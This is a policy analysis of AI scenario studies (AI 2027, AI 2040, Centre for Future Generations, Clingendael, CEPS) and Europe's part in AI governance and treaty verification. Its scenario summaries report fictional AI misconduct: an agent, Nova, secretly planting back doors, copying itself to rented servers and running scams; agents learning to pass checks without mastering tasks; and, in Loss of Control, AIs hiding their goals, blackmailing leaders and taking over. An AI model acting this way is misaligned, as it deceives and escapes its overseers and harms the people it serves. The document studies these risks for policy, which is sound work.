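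Finally, AI 2027 assumes that only the White House can stop OpenBrain. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do it. The EU is at least as slow and knows even less. Others with more leverage also fail. Competing American companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain in July 2027, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President refuses because America is winning. Since he rejects an offer from the one country that could go to war over the issue, a European summit is unlikely to change his mind.

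Other omissions do look like simplifications for the sake of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues use one fictional company per superpower to avoid singling out real ones, and they similarly merge Paris, Brussels and The Hague into "European leaders". The clearest omission of this kind comes in August 2028 in the slowdown ending, when chip factories switch to new chips that can run only AIs that obey the treaty. The countries that host and equip those factories have no say, and speed no longer explains this, because the replacement takes several months and the danger of war has receded.

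Third countries have no part in checking the treaty either. An appendix lists four ways for the United States and China to verify an agreement: intelligence agencies, switching chips off under inspection, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and AI lie detectors. In the most detailed proposal, each side helps design and install the devices that monitor the other. A neutral inspector might be useful because the two governments distrust each other so much, but the team doesn't discuss one.

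### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 forum post, points out that even in this "slowdown" the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

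Under the deal, each country first declares its chips and stops training new models. Auditors from each country then check the other's data centres, while auditors in the chip factories make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States could then be confident that it was observing at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and that China would have similar knowledge of America's. After long negotiations, companies start training again, but they have to publish their research methods. A government that dislikes what a company in another country is doing can press for a ban.

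AI 2040 recommends a deal "between all major world powers", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly. The arrangement among the participating governments is called the Consortium. The deal would presumably include the EU or its largest members, but the plot is mostly about the US and Chinese governments.

### What other countries get

AI 2040 has no formal voting rule. The closest it comes is a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a forum writer. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The President phones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the long run, governments everywhere ban practices that a majority of nations "(weighted by bargaining clout)"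 considers unsafe.

Whether this gives Europe any influence depends on how clout is divided. If clout followed compute, the United States would have a majority by itself. Suppose instead that the United States has 45 per cent of the clout, China 35, Europe 10 and everyone else 10. The United States could then pass a ban with only Europe's support, while China would need both Europe and everyone else, so each would have a reason to court Europe.

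But the deal also includes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each superpower can destroy the other's AI data centres if it is willing to lose its own. Any majority would find it hard to overrule a country that can do that. If both superpowers have a veto in practice, Europe's vote never decides the outcome, although its arguments might still persuade one of them.

The critique's writer questions whether the United States or China would ever let other nations break a tie between them. He or she doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to the risk of being outvoted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation. He offered to adopt a better design if somebody proposed one, so Europeans who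 want a seat with defined rights could propose a design that includes it.

Some smaller countries do get a concrete role. To make the threat of destruction credible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the rival's forces could move in quickly, so the owner would destroy the chips rather than lose them. Canada and Mongolia receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy in return. The arrangement favours countries that border a superpower over countries like Norway, which American troops could also reach, but less quickly than Canada.

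Europe might gain more from the rule on publishing research. If every leading company had to reveal its methods, a European developer could copy them, and its remaining problems would be chips, staff and money. In his reply, the author argues that the plan would leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI. That would make it considerably cheaper for Europe to be a contender than it is now.

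Two other parts of the plan could hurt Europe. It bans new advanced open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off, although the author thinks the plan would still work without the ban. It also gives governments technical access to almost everything people do with AI in the monitored data centres. The plan caps computing power for guaranteed private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use without a privacy guarantee. Governments that Europeans can't vote out could monitor any of their work that passed through those data centres, and it is hard to see how that could comply with the GDPR.

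### ASML and the enforcement of a deal

The audits in *AI 2040* take place in data centres and chip factories, and the most advanced factories can't operate without ASML's EUV machines. The 700 or so expected by 2031 are much easier to track than many millions of chips, so ASML's sales and maintenance records would be an obvious place to look for signs of an undeclared factory.

These records would probably help China more than the United States. China can't buy EUV machines, so a secret Chinese factory would have to use older or Chinese-made equipment. The factories that supply American companies use EUV, and Beijing would want to know that none of their output was going to an undeclared American site. The Netherlands could let Chinese auditors see where every machine is. Europe would then be a useful broker for both sides, since Washington also wants Beijing to trust the deal.

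ASML would matter even more in a plan that limited the number of chips, because a government would find few better places to apply the limits than the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. In the forum discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter prefers a version of the deal that relies on heavily restricting the supply of compute, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

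In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the Consortium tries to hold back algorithms but lets compute grow to a cap of 100 billion H100-equivalents, 40,000 times what OpenBrain has in late 2025 at the start of *AI 2027*. Growth on that scale would make ASML extremely valuable, at least until someone used AI to design a replacement for its machines.

### Should Europe have a larger part?

The best argument for leaving Europe out is that it has no frontier developer. A forecaster has to concentrate on the decisions that change the outcome, and in *AI 2027* one company and one government make nearly all of them. More European scenes would have lengthened the story without changing its ending. The scenario also barely mentions Congress and the courts, and it leaves out Japan entirely.

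Europe controls a large market and, through the Dutch company ASML, a chip bottleneck. The United States takes the bottleneck seriously, and in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the AI supply chain. The Science Business article *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called the absence of the EU, and specifically the Netherlands, "the big omission" because of ASML. In *AI 2027*, Washington tightens its chip export controls twice in five months, and no one consults the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports.

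It is less clear that Europe would ever use the bottleneck against the United States. The EU was later set to join Pax Silica, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, and the alliance also coordinates export controls against China. Membership would give Europe more opportunity to be heard in Washington but make it harder for Europe to threaten a refusal of its own.

Europe would have to use access to its market as leverage early. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute, so it needs paying customers and confident investors, and losing the European market would presumably hurt it with both. In 2027 it keeps its best models for its own research, so threatening its European sales becomes much less effective.

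The disagreement is mostly about pace. If AI develops as quickly as in *AI 2027*, neither a Dutch export ban nor an EU fine would take effect in time, and *AI 2027* was right to give Europe a small role. At a fifth of that speed, both could matter a great deal, and leaving them out of a scenario would be an important omission.

This defence doesn't work for *AI 2040*, which aims to spread development over a decade. The Netherlands would have years to help or obstruct the audits. A plan has to give everyone it depends on a reason to cooperate, and an arrangement in which two presidents settle matters by phone gives the Dutch government little reason to let auditors see ASML's records. The lack of defined rights for third countries therefore weakens the plan as well as being unfair to them.

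### Who read the scenarios

*AI 2027* reached people with power over these decisions. It was "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance", according to the forum post about its sequel. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, recommended *AI 2027* as a way to notice important questions.

We can't tell what Vance thought of AI 2027 from the fact that he read it. But an American official who took the story as a guide would learn that allies find out late, that giving them old models keeps them quiet for a while, and that their protests have no consequences. If officials act on that, the forecast could help bring about the treatment of Europe that it describes. The team didn't recommend this treatment and explicitly declined to endorse many of the choices in either ending.

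*AI 2040* may be less persuasive to politicians. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion from its release, wondered who such documents are for and suspected that much of it was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. It is also much more demanding to act on, since its plan would require an American president to let Chinese auditors into American data centres.

The *AI 2027* team invited people who disagreed with the scenario to write their own, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. *AI 2027* also became a model for *Europe 2031*, which follows a similar race from the European side.

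## Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which describes five separate futures with two endings each. *AI 2027*, by contrast, follows a single race. Europe has something to do in all five futures, so *Advanced AI* is more useful than *AI 2027* for understanding what decides Europe's role. Juijn later co-wrote *Europe 2031*.

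### How the team arrived at five

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of answers to a set of questions and discarding those that make no sense. It drew its nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, from a list of 25 factors. It removed factors it saw mainly as causes of others, such as a global recession, or mainly as consequences, such as job losses.

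The Centre gives four rules for discarding combinations, and applying all four leaves 210. The team then settled on five stories by discussion, so the choice rested mostly on judgement, though the method did force the team to consider combinations it might have overlooked. One rule, which matters for Europe, excludes any world in which the United States and China race for a decisive advantage before AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, because the team thought AI would not become a security priority without such gains.

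About 20 outside experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, commented on drafts. They came from universities, civil society and government, and the team excluded reviewers with direct ties to industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but added an ending with a lasting standoff after experts objected. Europe gains more power in that ending than in any other.

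Özcan and colleagues place the stories on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how far its development is concentrated in a few hands, and call the positions approximate. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI and fast in Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. In the Centre's projections, compute for the largest training run at first grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, threefold in Big AI and 3.5-fold in Takeoff. These rates are fairly close, and the stories differ more in what developers get for their compute.

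### Plateau

In Plateau, developers run out of good data. They train agents by letting them attempt tasks while software checks the results, but each field needs its own checking software, and the agents often learn to pass the checks without mastering the task. The agents also still lose track during long jobs. A trade war makes American data centres more expensive, and investors lose patience and stop funding ever larger training runs.

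Europe uses the pause to catch up and almost becomes a contender. Its governments announce projects worth billions of euros, often with private money from the Middle East, and before the end of 2025 one unnamed member state's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. Europe can catch up with less money because progress at the frontier has nearly stopped. Developers also learn to compress the best models into versions that run on a laptop, so Europe's shortage of data centres matters less.

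The story splits in 2027, when FrontierAI, the leading American developer, finishes one last enormous training run. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap open models remain, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool that most people can afford. Europe isn't mentioned again, though it would presumably do well.

In Decentralised Mayhem the run succeeds, and another American company soon releases the weights of a comparable model with safeguards against malicious retraining. EU governments see no reason to restrict such models, which let them use AI in public services while keeping sensitive data at home. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards, and ransomware attacks hit retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The EU then gives its cybersecurity agency police powers and, like the United States and China, bans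 open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Europe acts as a regulator only after the damage, partly because it had come to depend on open models.

### Big AI

In the Big AI scenario, agents become very useful but still need human supervision. Access to compute determines who can build the best agents, and a handful of American companies have most of the compute. Developers stop releasing their best models openly because of investor pressure and worries about liability. Europe stalls because permits take too long and member states argue over where to build the planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models.

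The Centre for Future Generations published the study as a PDF and as a web edition, *The future of AI*. The two are nearly identical except in the Big AI scenario, where the outcome for Europe differs.

In the web edition's first ending, The Agent Economy, the US bans the open release of large models. The EU responds by requiring developers who take public money to release their models openly. A European company, NimbusAI, uses a new European-built cluster to train a model that rivals the top American systems in most popular tasks, and sells it to governments and regulated industries. Because Europe now has its own alternative, the EU can resist American lobbying, and only one of the five big American providers leaves. Europe is both a contender and a regulator, and its success as a contender makes its rules enforceable.

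The second ending, Silicon Blackmail, begins with an American order that bars cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, even abroad. The European Commission retaliates with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two American companies suspend their European operations. By late 2028 the other three hint that they will follow. The Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks American companies begin pausing services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

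The PDF by Özcan and colleagues gives a different account, in which the gigafactories start opening in early 2026 with as much compute as the largest American data centres, yet European AI stays 12 to 18 months behind the frontier. Europe doesn't appear in The Agent Economy. In Silicon Blackmail, the dominant companies threaten to leave over stricter data protection rules, and the EU weakens them after months of talks.

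So the same technical assumptions produce a successful contender, a regulator that loses its suppliers, a regulator that backs down and a bystander. NimbusAI accounts for much of the difference, since a threat to leave Europe is weaker when customers have an alternative. But NimbusAI's success is the least explained step in the story. In early 2027 Europe is short of infrastructure, capital and talent, and within the year it has a model that can compete with America's. The web edition attributes this to the new cluster, but in the PDF Europe also has clusters and still doesn't catch up.

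### Arms Race

In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments come to believe that AI will decide which of them is stronger. America brings its three leading developers into a secret project, while China merges its companies into a state consortium and steals American models. Neither side can check what the other is doing. European systems are about nine months behind in mid-2026 and build on Chinese open models. European governments are busy with defence because America has reduced its support for Ukraine.

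The United States turns out to control Europe's leverage over chips. In 2027 it uses its export rules to stop European makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from selling tools or spare parts to China, and gives the EU no warning. The President of the Commission retaliates by hinting in a speech that the secret American project exists. Washington threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements.

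In July 2028 China proposes that it and the United States pause military AI. Britain and India try to arrange talks, but Washington refuses because nobody could verify the pause. This is probably the moment in the five stories when European preparation could have made the most difference. If Europe had been able to offer a working verification system, Washington would have lost its stated reason for refusing, although it might have found another because it was winning the race.

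In the ending Hot War, China invades Taiwan a month later, and the two powers bomb each other's data centres. Europe isn't mentioned.

In Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan instead, and a nuclear standoff forces both sides to limit their military AI programmes. Neither trusts the other to comply, so the EU and several neutral countries offer to mediate. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories, aided by satellite images, tamper-evident cameras and hardware tracking. Each new crisis leads the two powers to give the auditors more authority. By early 2029 the EU is at the centre of enforcement and argues that it can't monitor systems it doesn't understand, so it needs advanced AI of its own. The United States and China agree, on condition that they jointly oversee Europe's AI supply chain.

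Europe thus becomes a broker first and a contender later. Its role as a broker is plausible, since fear of nuclear war gives both governments good reason to want a third party. It is less plausible that they would then let Europe become a contender. Inspectors need expertise and access, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites without having any weapons, and either superpower could have offered the EU access to models instead of agreeing to a third rival.

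### Diplomacy

Diplomacy also assumes fast progress, with AI helping to improve AI, but the public learns that developers struggle to control their models. While helping FrontierAI's engineers with security, an agent called Nova secretly builds back doors into the company's systems. After its release, a user keeps asking Nova for quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams. The sum is small, but the incident frightens voters and governments everywhere.

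Britain does more than the EU at first. Its AI Security Institute coordinates researchers from several countries, and its government co-hosts a summit with Canada before the incident. After a second summit in Washington, the European Commission reserves 35 per cent of the gigafactories' compute for safety research under a new "CERN for AI". The pledge encourages the leading companies to share their safety techniques openly, a rare case in these stories of EU spending changing what American developers do.

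The American and Chinese presidents still make the most important decision without Europe. In 2029 they agree over a hotline to stop companies from releasing more capable models, while allowing development to continue in-house.

In the Licensed Utopia ending, FrontierAI finds a way to detect whether a model is deceiving its users. European academics help turn this into a general solution, and in 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies need a licence to build advanced AI and pay a 25 per cent tax, which the signatories share according to population and development needs. A supermajority of signatories must approve any increase in permitted capability. Europe is an ally with a vote, but other members resist its proposal to keep the models in secure public data centres.

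In Unstable Pause, the ban on releases unintentionally causes safety research to fall behind. Researchers outside America can no longer get the newest models, so they test their safety ideas on older ones that may not be capable enough to hide deception. In 2031, Washington and Beijing start using their best systems in secret government projects. Europe has become a bystander, and its future depends largely on a discovery in an American laboratory.

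### Takeoff

In Takeoff, AI agents triple the pace of research at the leading American and Chinese companies by late 2027 and do nearly all of the research by summer 2028. Each government supports its country's leading developer, and neither wants to lose six months to safety testing.

Europe stops trying to compete in 2027. A Chinese company, UnboundAI, gives away very good agents, relations with Washington are poor, and European leaders no longer see why they need their own developer. They concentrate on responsible adoption and make the AI Act's Code of Practice more lenient towards open models than towards closed American ones. In 2028 Europe leads an effort to create global biosecurity rules. UnboundAI consults EU policymakers before it openly releases two superintelligent models, but there is no sign that their opinion affects the decision. Terrorists then use one of the models to make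 a virus, and only cancelled flights and a strict lockdown prevent an epidemic.

Europe has no role in either ending, and by 2030 no European government can make a decision that would lead to one rather than the other. In The Cognitive Revolution, AI systems run an extremely rich world and people slowly decide what they want from it. In Loss of Control, the systems have been hiding their real goals. They kill or blackmail political leaders, build a common successor and confine humanity to reserves, where 220 million people are left by 2196.

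### Does Europe matter more when progress is slow?

Comparing Plateau with Takeoff suggests that Europe's role grows as AI progress slows and development spreads to more companies and countries. The other endings make this less plausible.

| Ending | Progress | Who leads development | Europe's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bright Winter | Gradual | Many companies | Almost a contender before the split, then not mentioned |
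| Decentralised Mayhem | Gradual | Many companies | Late regulator |
| The Agent Economy | Gradual | A few American companies | Contender and regulator (web) or absent (PDF) |
| Silicon Blackmail | Gradual | A few American companies | Regulator that loses services (web) or backs down (PDF) |
| Hot War | Fast | Two state projects | Absent |
| Multipolar World | Fast | Two state projects | Broker, then contender |
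| Licensed Utopia | Fast | A few licensed companies | Ally with a vote |
| Unstable Pause | Fast | American and Chinese companies | Bystander |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Fastest | Two leaders, with open models | Absent |
| Loss of Control | Fastest | Two leaders, with open models | Absent |

Plateau, Hot War and Unstable Pause fit well. Licensed Utopia is an exception, and Multipolar World is the clearest one, because Europe gains the most power in a fast race between two state projects. Takeoff fits on speed but not on concentration, since Europe has almost no influence even though anyone can download a superintelligent model. Silicon Blackmail doesn't fit on speed, because gradual progress leaves Europe dependent on a few suppliers.

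Comparing two endings of the same scenario shows more about what determines Europe's role than comparing different scenarios, because the endings share everything up to the split. In Arms Race, Diplomacy and Big AI (at least in its web version), Europe's position differs greatly between the endings, even though speed and concentration were the same at the split. So these two factors can't determine Europe's role by themselves.

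Part of the link with concentration is also true by definition. If a European company reaches the frontier, that same event makes development less concentrated and Europe a contender, so neither result causes the other. The team had ruled out an arms race with gradual progress, so the stories can't show whether Europe is weak in Arms Race because AI improves quickly or because two superpowers are close to war. The nine questions barely touch on Europe's behaviour, so the team added it while writing each story, and the pattern mostly reflects what they found believable.

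Two mechanisms explain the ten endings better than the axes do. Europe gains influence when it can replace American models with something nearly as good, as in Plateau and the web version of The Agent Economy. It also gains influence when the superpowers need other countries to make an agreement work, as in Multipolar World and Licensed Utopia. Slow progress helps with the first. The second depends more on a crisis that frightens both superpowers, though it still requires enough time to send inspectors and build monitoring equipment.

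### Twenty options for all five futures

The study came with only general advice. In the press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the Centre for Future Generations pointed out that EU rules take years to make while AI changes within months, and asked for more technical expertise, faster policymaking and better foresight. Its follow-up report, *AI Preparedness* (2026), contains twenty specific options meant to help Europe in all five futures.

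The Centre started with more than forty candidate options, mainly from its own earlier research and the report by Negele and colleagues. Seven of its staff independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also stated their confidence in each option and chose their ten favourites. The Centre kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and favourites. If three or more scorers thought an option carried serious risks in a particular scenario, the Centre flagged it as controversial but didn't necessarily drop it.

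The twenty options include a single European capital market, faster permits for data centres in special zones and AI-powered cyber defence. More ambitious ones are a CERN for AI and the technology to verify international agreements.

Hiring AI experts into government is the best example of the method, because a government that understands the technology will make better decisions whether AI stalls or takes off. A Dutch advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that didn't mention large language models, and published it three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. When nobody knows which future is coming, it makes sense to start with measures that help either way, and this test is a reasonable way to find them.

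But the test doesn't measure how much an option helps. Suppose one policy is worth 2 points in each of the five futures, while another is worth 20 points in Takeoff and nothing elsewhere. The first is more robust, but the second is worth more on average if Takeoff is more than 10 per cent likely. The Centre chose not to assign probabilities, so it can't make this comparison. Its selection also favours feasible measures over controversial ones, some of which a government might need in an emergency.

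The Centre published a verdict for each scenario but not for each ending, which hides important differences between endings. It rates stronger chip leverage as most valuable in Arms Race and Big AI. In Arms Race, however, Washington decides what European equipment makers may sell to China, and Europe gives way when it protests. The Centre also considers promoting the Code of Practice critical in Big AI, because voluntary adoption by the dominant companies would help prevent lock-in. In Silicon Blackmail, those companies leave when Brussels enforces its rules more strictly. Both options may still be good ideas, but the verdicts depend on cooperation that is missing from at least one version of the future.

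In twenty verdicts, the seven scorers found no option harmful in any future, although the Centre warns that the same policy can be essential in one and counterproductive in another. The Centre may have selected its options well, or the scorers may have been unlikely to find many failures because they were colleagues judging their own organisation's proposals against its own stories. Scorers from finance ministries or chip companies would have been a harder test.

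The results also apply only to the futures in the set, which leaves out a world where open models are powerful but rarely misused. Research on making open models harder to misuse is one of the Centre's most urgent options, but it would be much less useful in that world.

Finally, the Centre scored the options one at a time but insists that they work only as a package. It says that partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results" and admits that its method doesn't capture how the options depend on one another. The EU will almost certainly adopt some and not others. The capital market, for example, has the lowest rating for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty. If the Centre is right that the options work only together, their individual scores are a poor guide to what Europe would gain from adopting some of them.

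### The scenarios at the end of 2026

The Centre stopped updating the stories in April 2025, long enough ago to check their opening chapters. It cited a finding by METR, a group that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled every seven months for six years. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. At the old pace they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

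Plateau has lost the most plausibility. In this scenario, agents still fail at long tasks in late 2026, and investors have stopped paying for larger training runs. But *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thinks share prices look stretched, so a crash could still come, but the world would then have far more capable AI than it does in Plateau. The scenario also has a European company nearly reaching the frontier by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. If progress stopped in 2028, Europe could still catch up as the scenario describes, but it would have much further to go.

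Big AI is right about Europe but wrong about the technology. In its Silicon Blackmail ending, agents still can't come up with promising hypotheses in 2028. But *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how an internal model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central conjecture of computer science. Open models also close in the scenario, which hasn't happened so far. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open models, though House chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work. European governments did struggle to build, as in the scenario. In the PDF, gigafactories open in early 2026, but the Centre still described them as planned that year. They were to have about 500,000 chips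 in total, when OpenAI alone had expected to have over a million by the end of 2025.

The three fast scenarios have held up better, though not in every respect. In Takeoff, AI has sped up overall research progress 1.5-fold by mid-2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration of its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), the laboratory's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI abilities are therefore at least as advanced as the fast scenarios assumed, but it's much less clear that research has sped up as much as it does in Takeoff.

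Events like some of those in Diplomacy have happened sooner than in the scenario. Nova escapes in late 2027, but OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the story, a safety-minded developer announces in 2029 that it can no longer prevent misuse of its newest model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The political response has been slower than in the story, where the Nova incident leads to an international summit within months. The Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit by California, which the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) covered in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

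Arms Race is the hardest scenario to check because only about 200 people know about the American project at this stage of the story. The threat in the scenario to cut Europe off from American AI has looked more realistic since June 2026, when Washington pushed Anthropic to block foreign users.

These changes are mostly bad news for Europe. The scenario in which it could catch up largely through its own efforts is now the least likely of the five. In the fast scenarios, Europe gains real influence only if Washington and Beijing want an agreement that others help to run. Europe can prepare for that moment but can't bring it about alone.

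## Workshop scenarios from Clingendael and CEPS

Two European think tanks published AI scenarios within days of each other in November 2025. The Clingendael Institute in The Hague examined how AI could affect Dutch national security over the next three to five years, and CEPS in Brussels looked at European jobs and innovation in 2045. Both gave a group of experts a grid of possible futures, rather than starting from a race between laboratories, and then asked what European governments should do.

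### How Clingendael made its tomorrows

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the country's digital infrastructure authority commissioned the Clingendael study, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025). The team first interviewed experts about the state of AI and drew ten conclusions. In one of them, they expect more efficient training methods to soon make computing thresholds like the AI Act's useless.

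In spring 2025, Clingendael and CEPS held a workshop with people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector. The scenario grid had two axes: whether the Netherlands and other EU countries have access to the newest AI, and how far AI spreads through devices and daily life. Participants also considered how available open-source models would be in each quadrant. The team dropped the quadrant closest to the present, where Europe has little access to AI and AI changes relatively little, and turned the other three into stories called "Plausible Tomorrows".

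In "AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam", open-source models dominate and anyone can use them, which gives Europe all the access it could want but gives criminals and terrorists the same access. A drone swarm, steered by software that reroutes it around jamming, blows up five container ships, and the police can't tell who sent it. Deepfakes flood the campaign for the 2029 European elections. Dutch agricultural and medical technology companies benefit from the same free models.

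In "A Fragile Power (Im)Balance", AI agents are everywhere. The United States and China lead in military AI, while the Netherlands has competitive second-tier models. Alphabet tries to buy rAIdar, a fictional Dutch company whose car-radar software has military uses, and the Dutch government blocks the deal. Then the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap weapon against missiles, China passes a copy to Russia, and Ukraine's drones become obsolete within weeks. Dutch hospitals use AI to halve the wait for a first diagnosis, but junior lawyers and programmers lose their jobs.

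### White flag festival

In the third story, "White Flag Festival", AI is just as widespread, but only the United States and China have advanced systems. Open models exist but are much worse.

In late 2025 President Trump tells the EU to choose between Chinese and American technology. If it keeps the Chinese products, he will cut off its access to American AI. He also wants the EU to drop most of its ethical AI rules and import much less from China. The EU already relies too heavily on American systems to refuse, so it complies. (*Europe 2031* has an American ultimatum too, over ASML.)

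American AI then takes over much of Europe's office work, and Europe pays so much for it that the EU's digital deficit becomes a trade deficit for the whole economy. Some politicians propose special taxes on AI and social media, but Trump threatens to leave NATO and the taxes are never introduced.

On 4 July 2029, an American company releases a model that lets Tesla's humanoid robots look after children. Electricity demand surges, and the power fails in the Netherlands and several other countries. On the same day, China puts new conditions on Russia's access to Chinese AI and robots. Huawei and other firms send out "security updates" that give Beijing oversight of Russia's automated industry. When some regions resist, parts of their power grids stop working and their robots wait for instructions from Beijing. On the third day of the Dutch blackout, a gadget lover named Sytse is surprised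 to feel relieved. He has to relearn how to plan a route and form an opinion, and wonders whether the data centres could stay off a little longer.

The Russian subplot is the most useful part of the story because it shows how dependence turns into control. China can take control without cutting Russia off, just by changing whose orders the machines follow.

The EU's surrender is less convincing. Cutting Europe off would have cost American companies much of their European revenue, and the Dutch government could have held back ASML's machines or spare parts. Nobody in the story uses either as leverage. ASML comes up only in the analysis that follows, where it is giving in to foreign pressure and about to leave the Netherlands. Perhaps 27 governments would give in that fast, but Gomes and colleagues don't argue that they would. In reality the EU kept its AI Act and now enforces the rules for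 frontier developers. The threat to cut Europe off seems more realistic, given Washington's pressure on Anthropic in June 2026.

Gomes and colleagues rated each scenario's impact on six Dutch security interests. "White Flag Festival" scored high on all six and the fragile balance scenario on three, while the Rotterdam scenario never scored above medium. They therefore consider dependence on foreign AI a bigger threat than drone attacks on the country's main port, even to Dutch territory, because Dutch forces would have to fight with second-rate technology.

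### Seven recommendations

Clingendael recommends that the Netherlands and the EU:

1. license and register risky autonomous machines such as advanced drones and humanoid robots, and limit where they can go;
2. require independent audits of software updates for any machine that moves by itself;
3. protect public debate through media literacy, rapid alerts about disinformation and firm enforcement of EU digital law;
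4. keep humans in charge in healthcare, justice and welfare wherever nobody can show that an algorithm is fair;
5. give people a right to deal with a human in some settings, such as a judge in court or a manager in a warehouse;
6. invest in strategic industries and raise Dutch research spending from 2.23 per cent of GDP to at least 3;
7. appoint a Dutch digital minister under the prime minister, with a permanent foresight staff.

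Most of these would help against drone attacks, disinformation or biased algorithms. Audits might also detect an update like Huawei's, but they can't make a supplier keep serving Europe. Only the investment would do much against an ultimatum.

The extra research money wouldn't make the Netherlands independent, though. The Dutch economy is worth roughly €1.1 trillion a year, so the increase would be €8–9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt, so spending the whole increase on them would add about a quarter of a gigawatt a year. The recommendation makes more sense as a way to build leverage, and Gomes and colleagues write about making Dutch industries "indispensable" as well as competitive. But that works only in fields the AI suppliers need, which include semiconductors but probably not agricultural technology, another of their priorities.

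Gomes and colleagues advised strongly opposing anyone who called for a pause in applying the AI Act, including Mario Draghi and the Swedish prime minister. But eight months later, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### The CEPS workshop

CEPS brought together 21 experts, six of them its own staff, for two days. The others included people from the OECD, LinkedIn, KPMG, the temporary employment industry and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*.

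The Google Foundation funded the project, according to CEPS's project page, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Walker (2023) had announced a €5 million fund for European policy research, with CEPS among the first recipients. There is little sign that the money softened the conclusions. The participants discussed taxes on AI profits, and a follow-up brief by Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) included a requirement for open-source development, to reduce dependence on a few dominant companies. But the report pays much less attention than Clingendael's to Europe's dependence on American companies, including Google.

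The workshop produced four macro-level scenarios about world politics and four micro-level scenarios about the workplace. At the macro level, participants asked whether countries would coordinate their AI governance and whether markets or governments would direct research. At the micro level, they asked whether AI would improve exponentially or logarithmically (with ever smaller gains) and whether it would automate people's work or help them do it better.

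A separate group worked on each level and wrote headlines from 2045. The groups then checked each other's logic, marking steps that followed with blue dots and steps that didn't with red dots. One participant imagined the EU turning itself into a theme park because it had no other way to stay relevant beside the United States and China. Some of the others thought this just extrapolated from the present.

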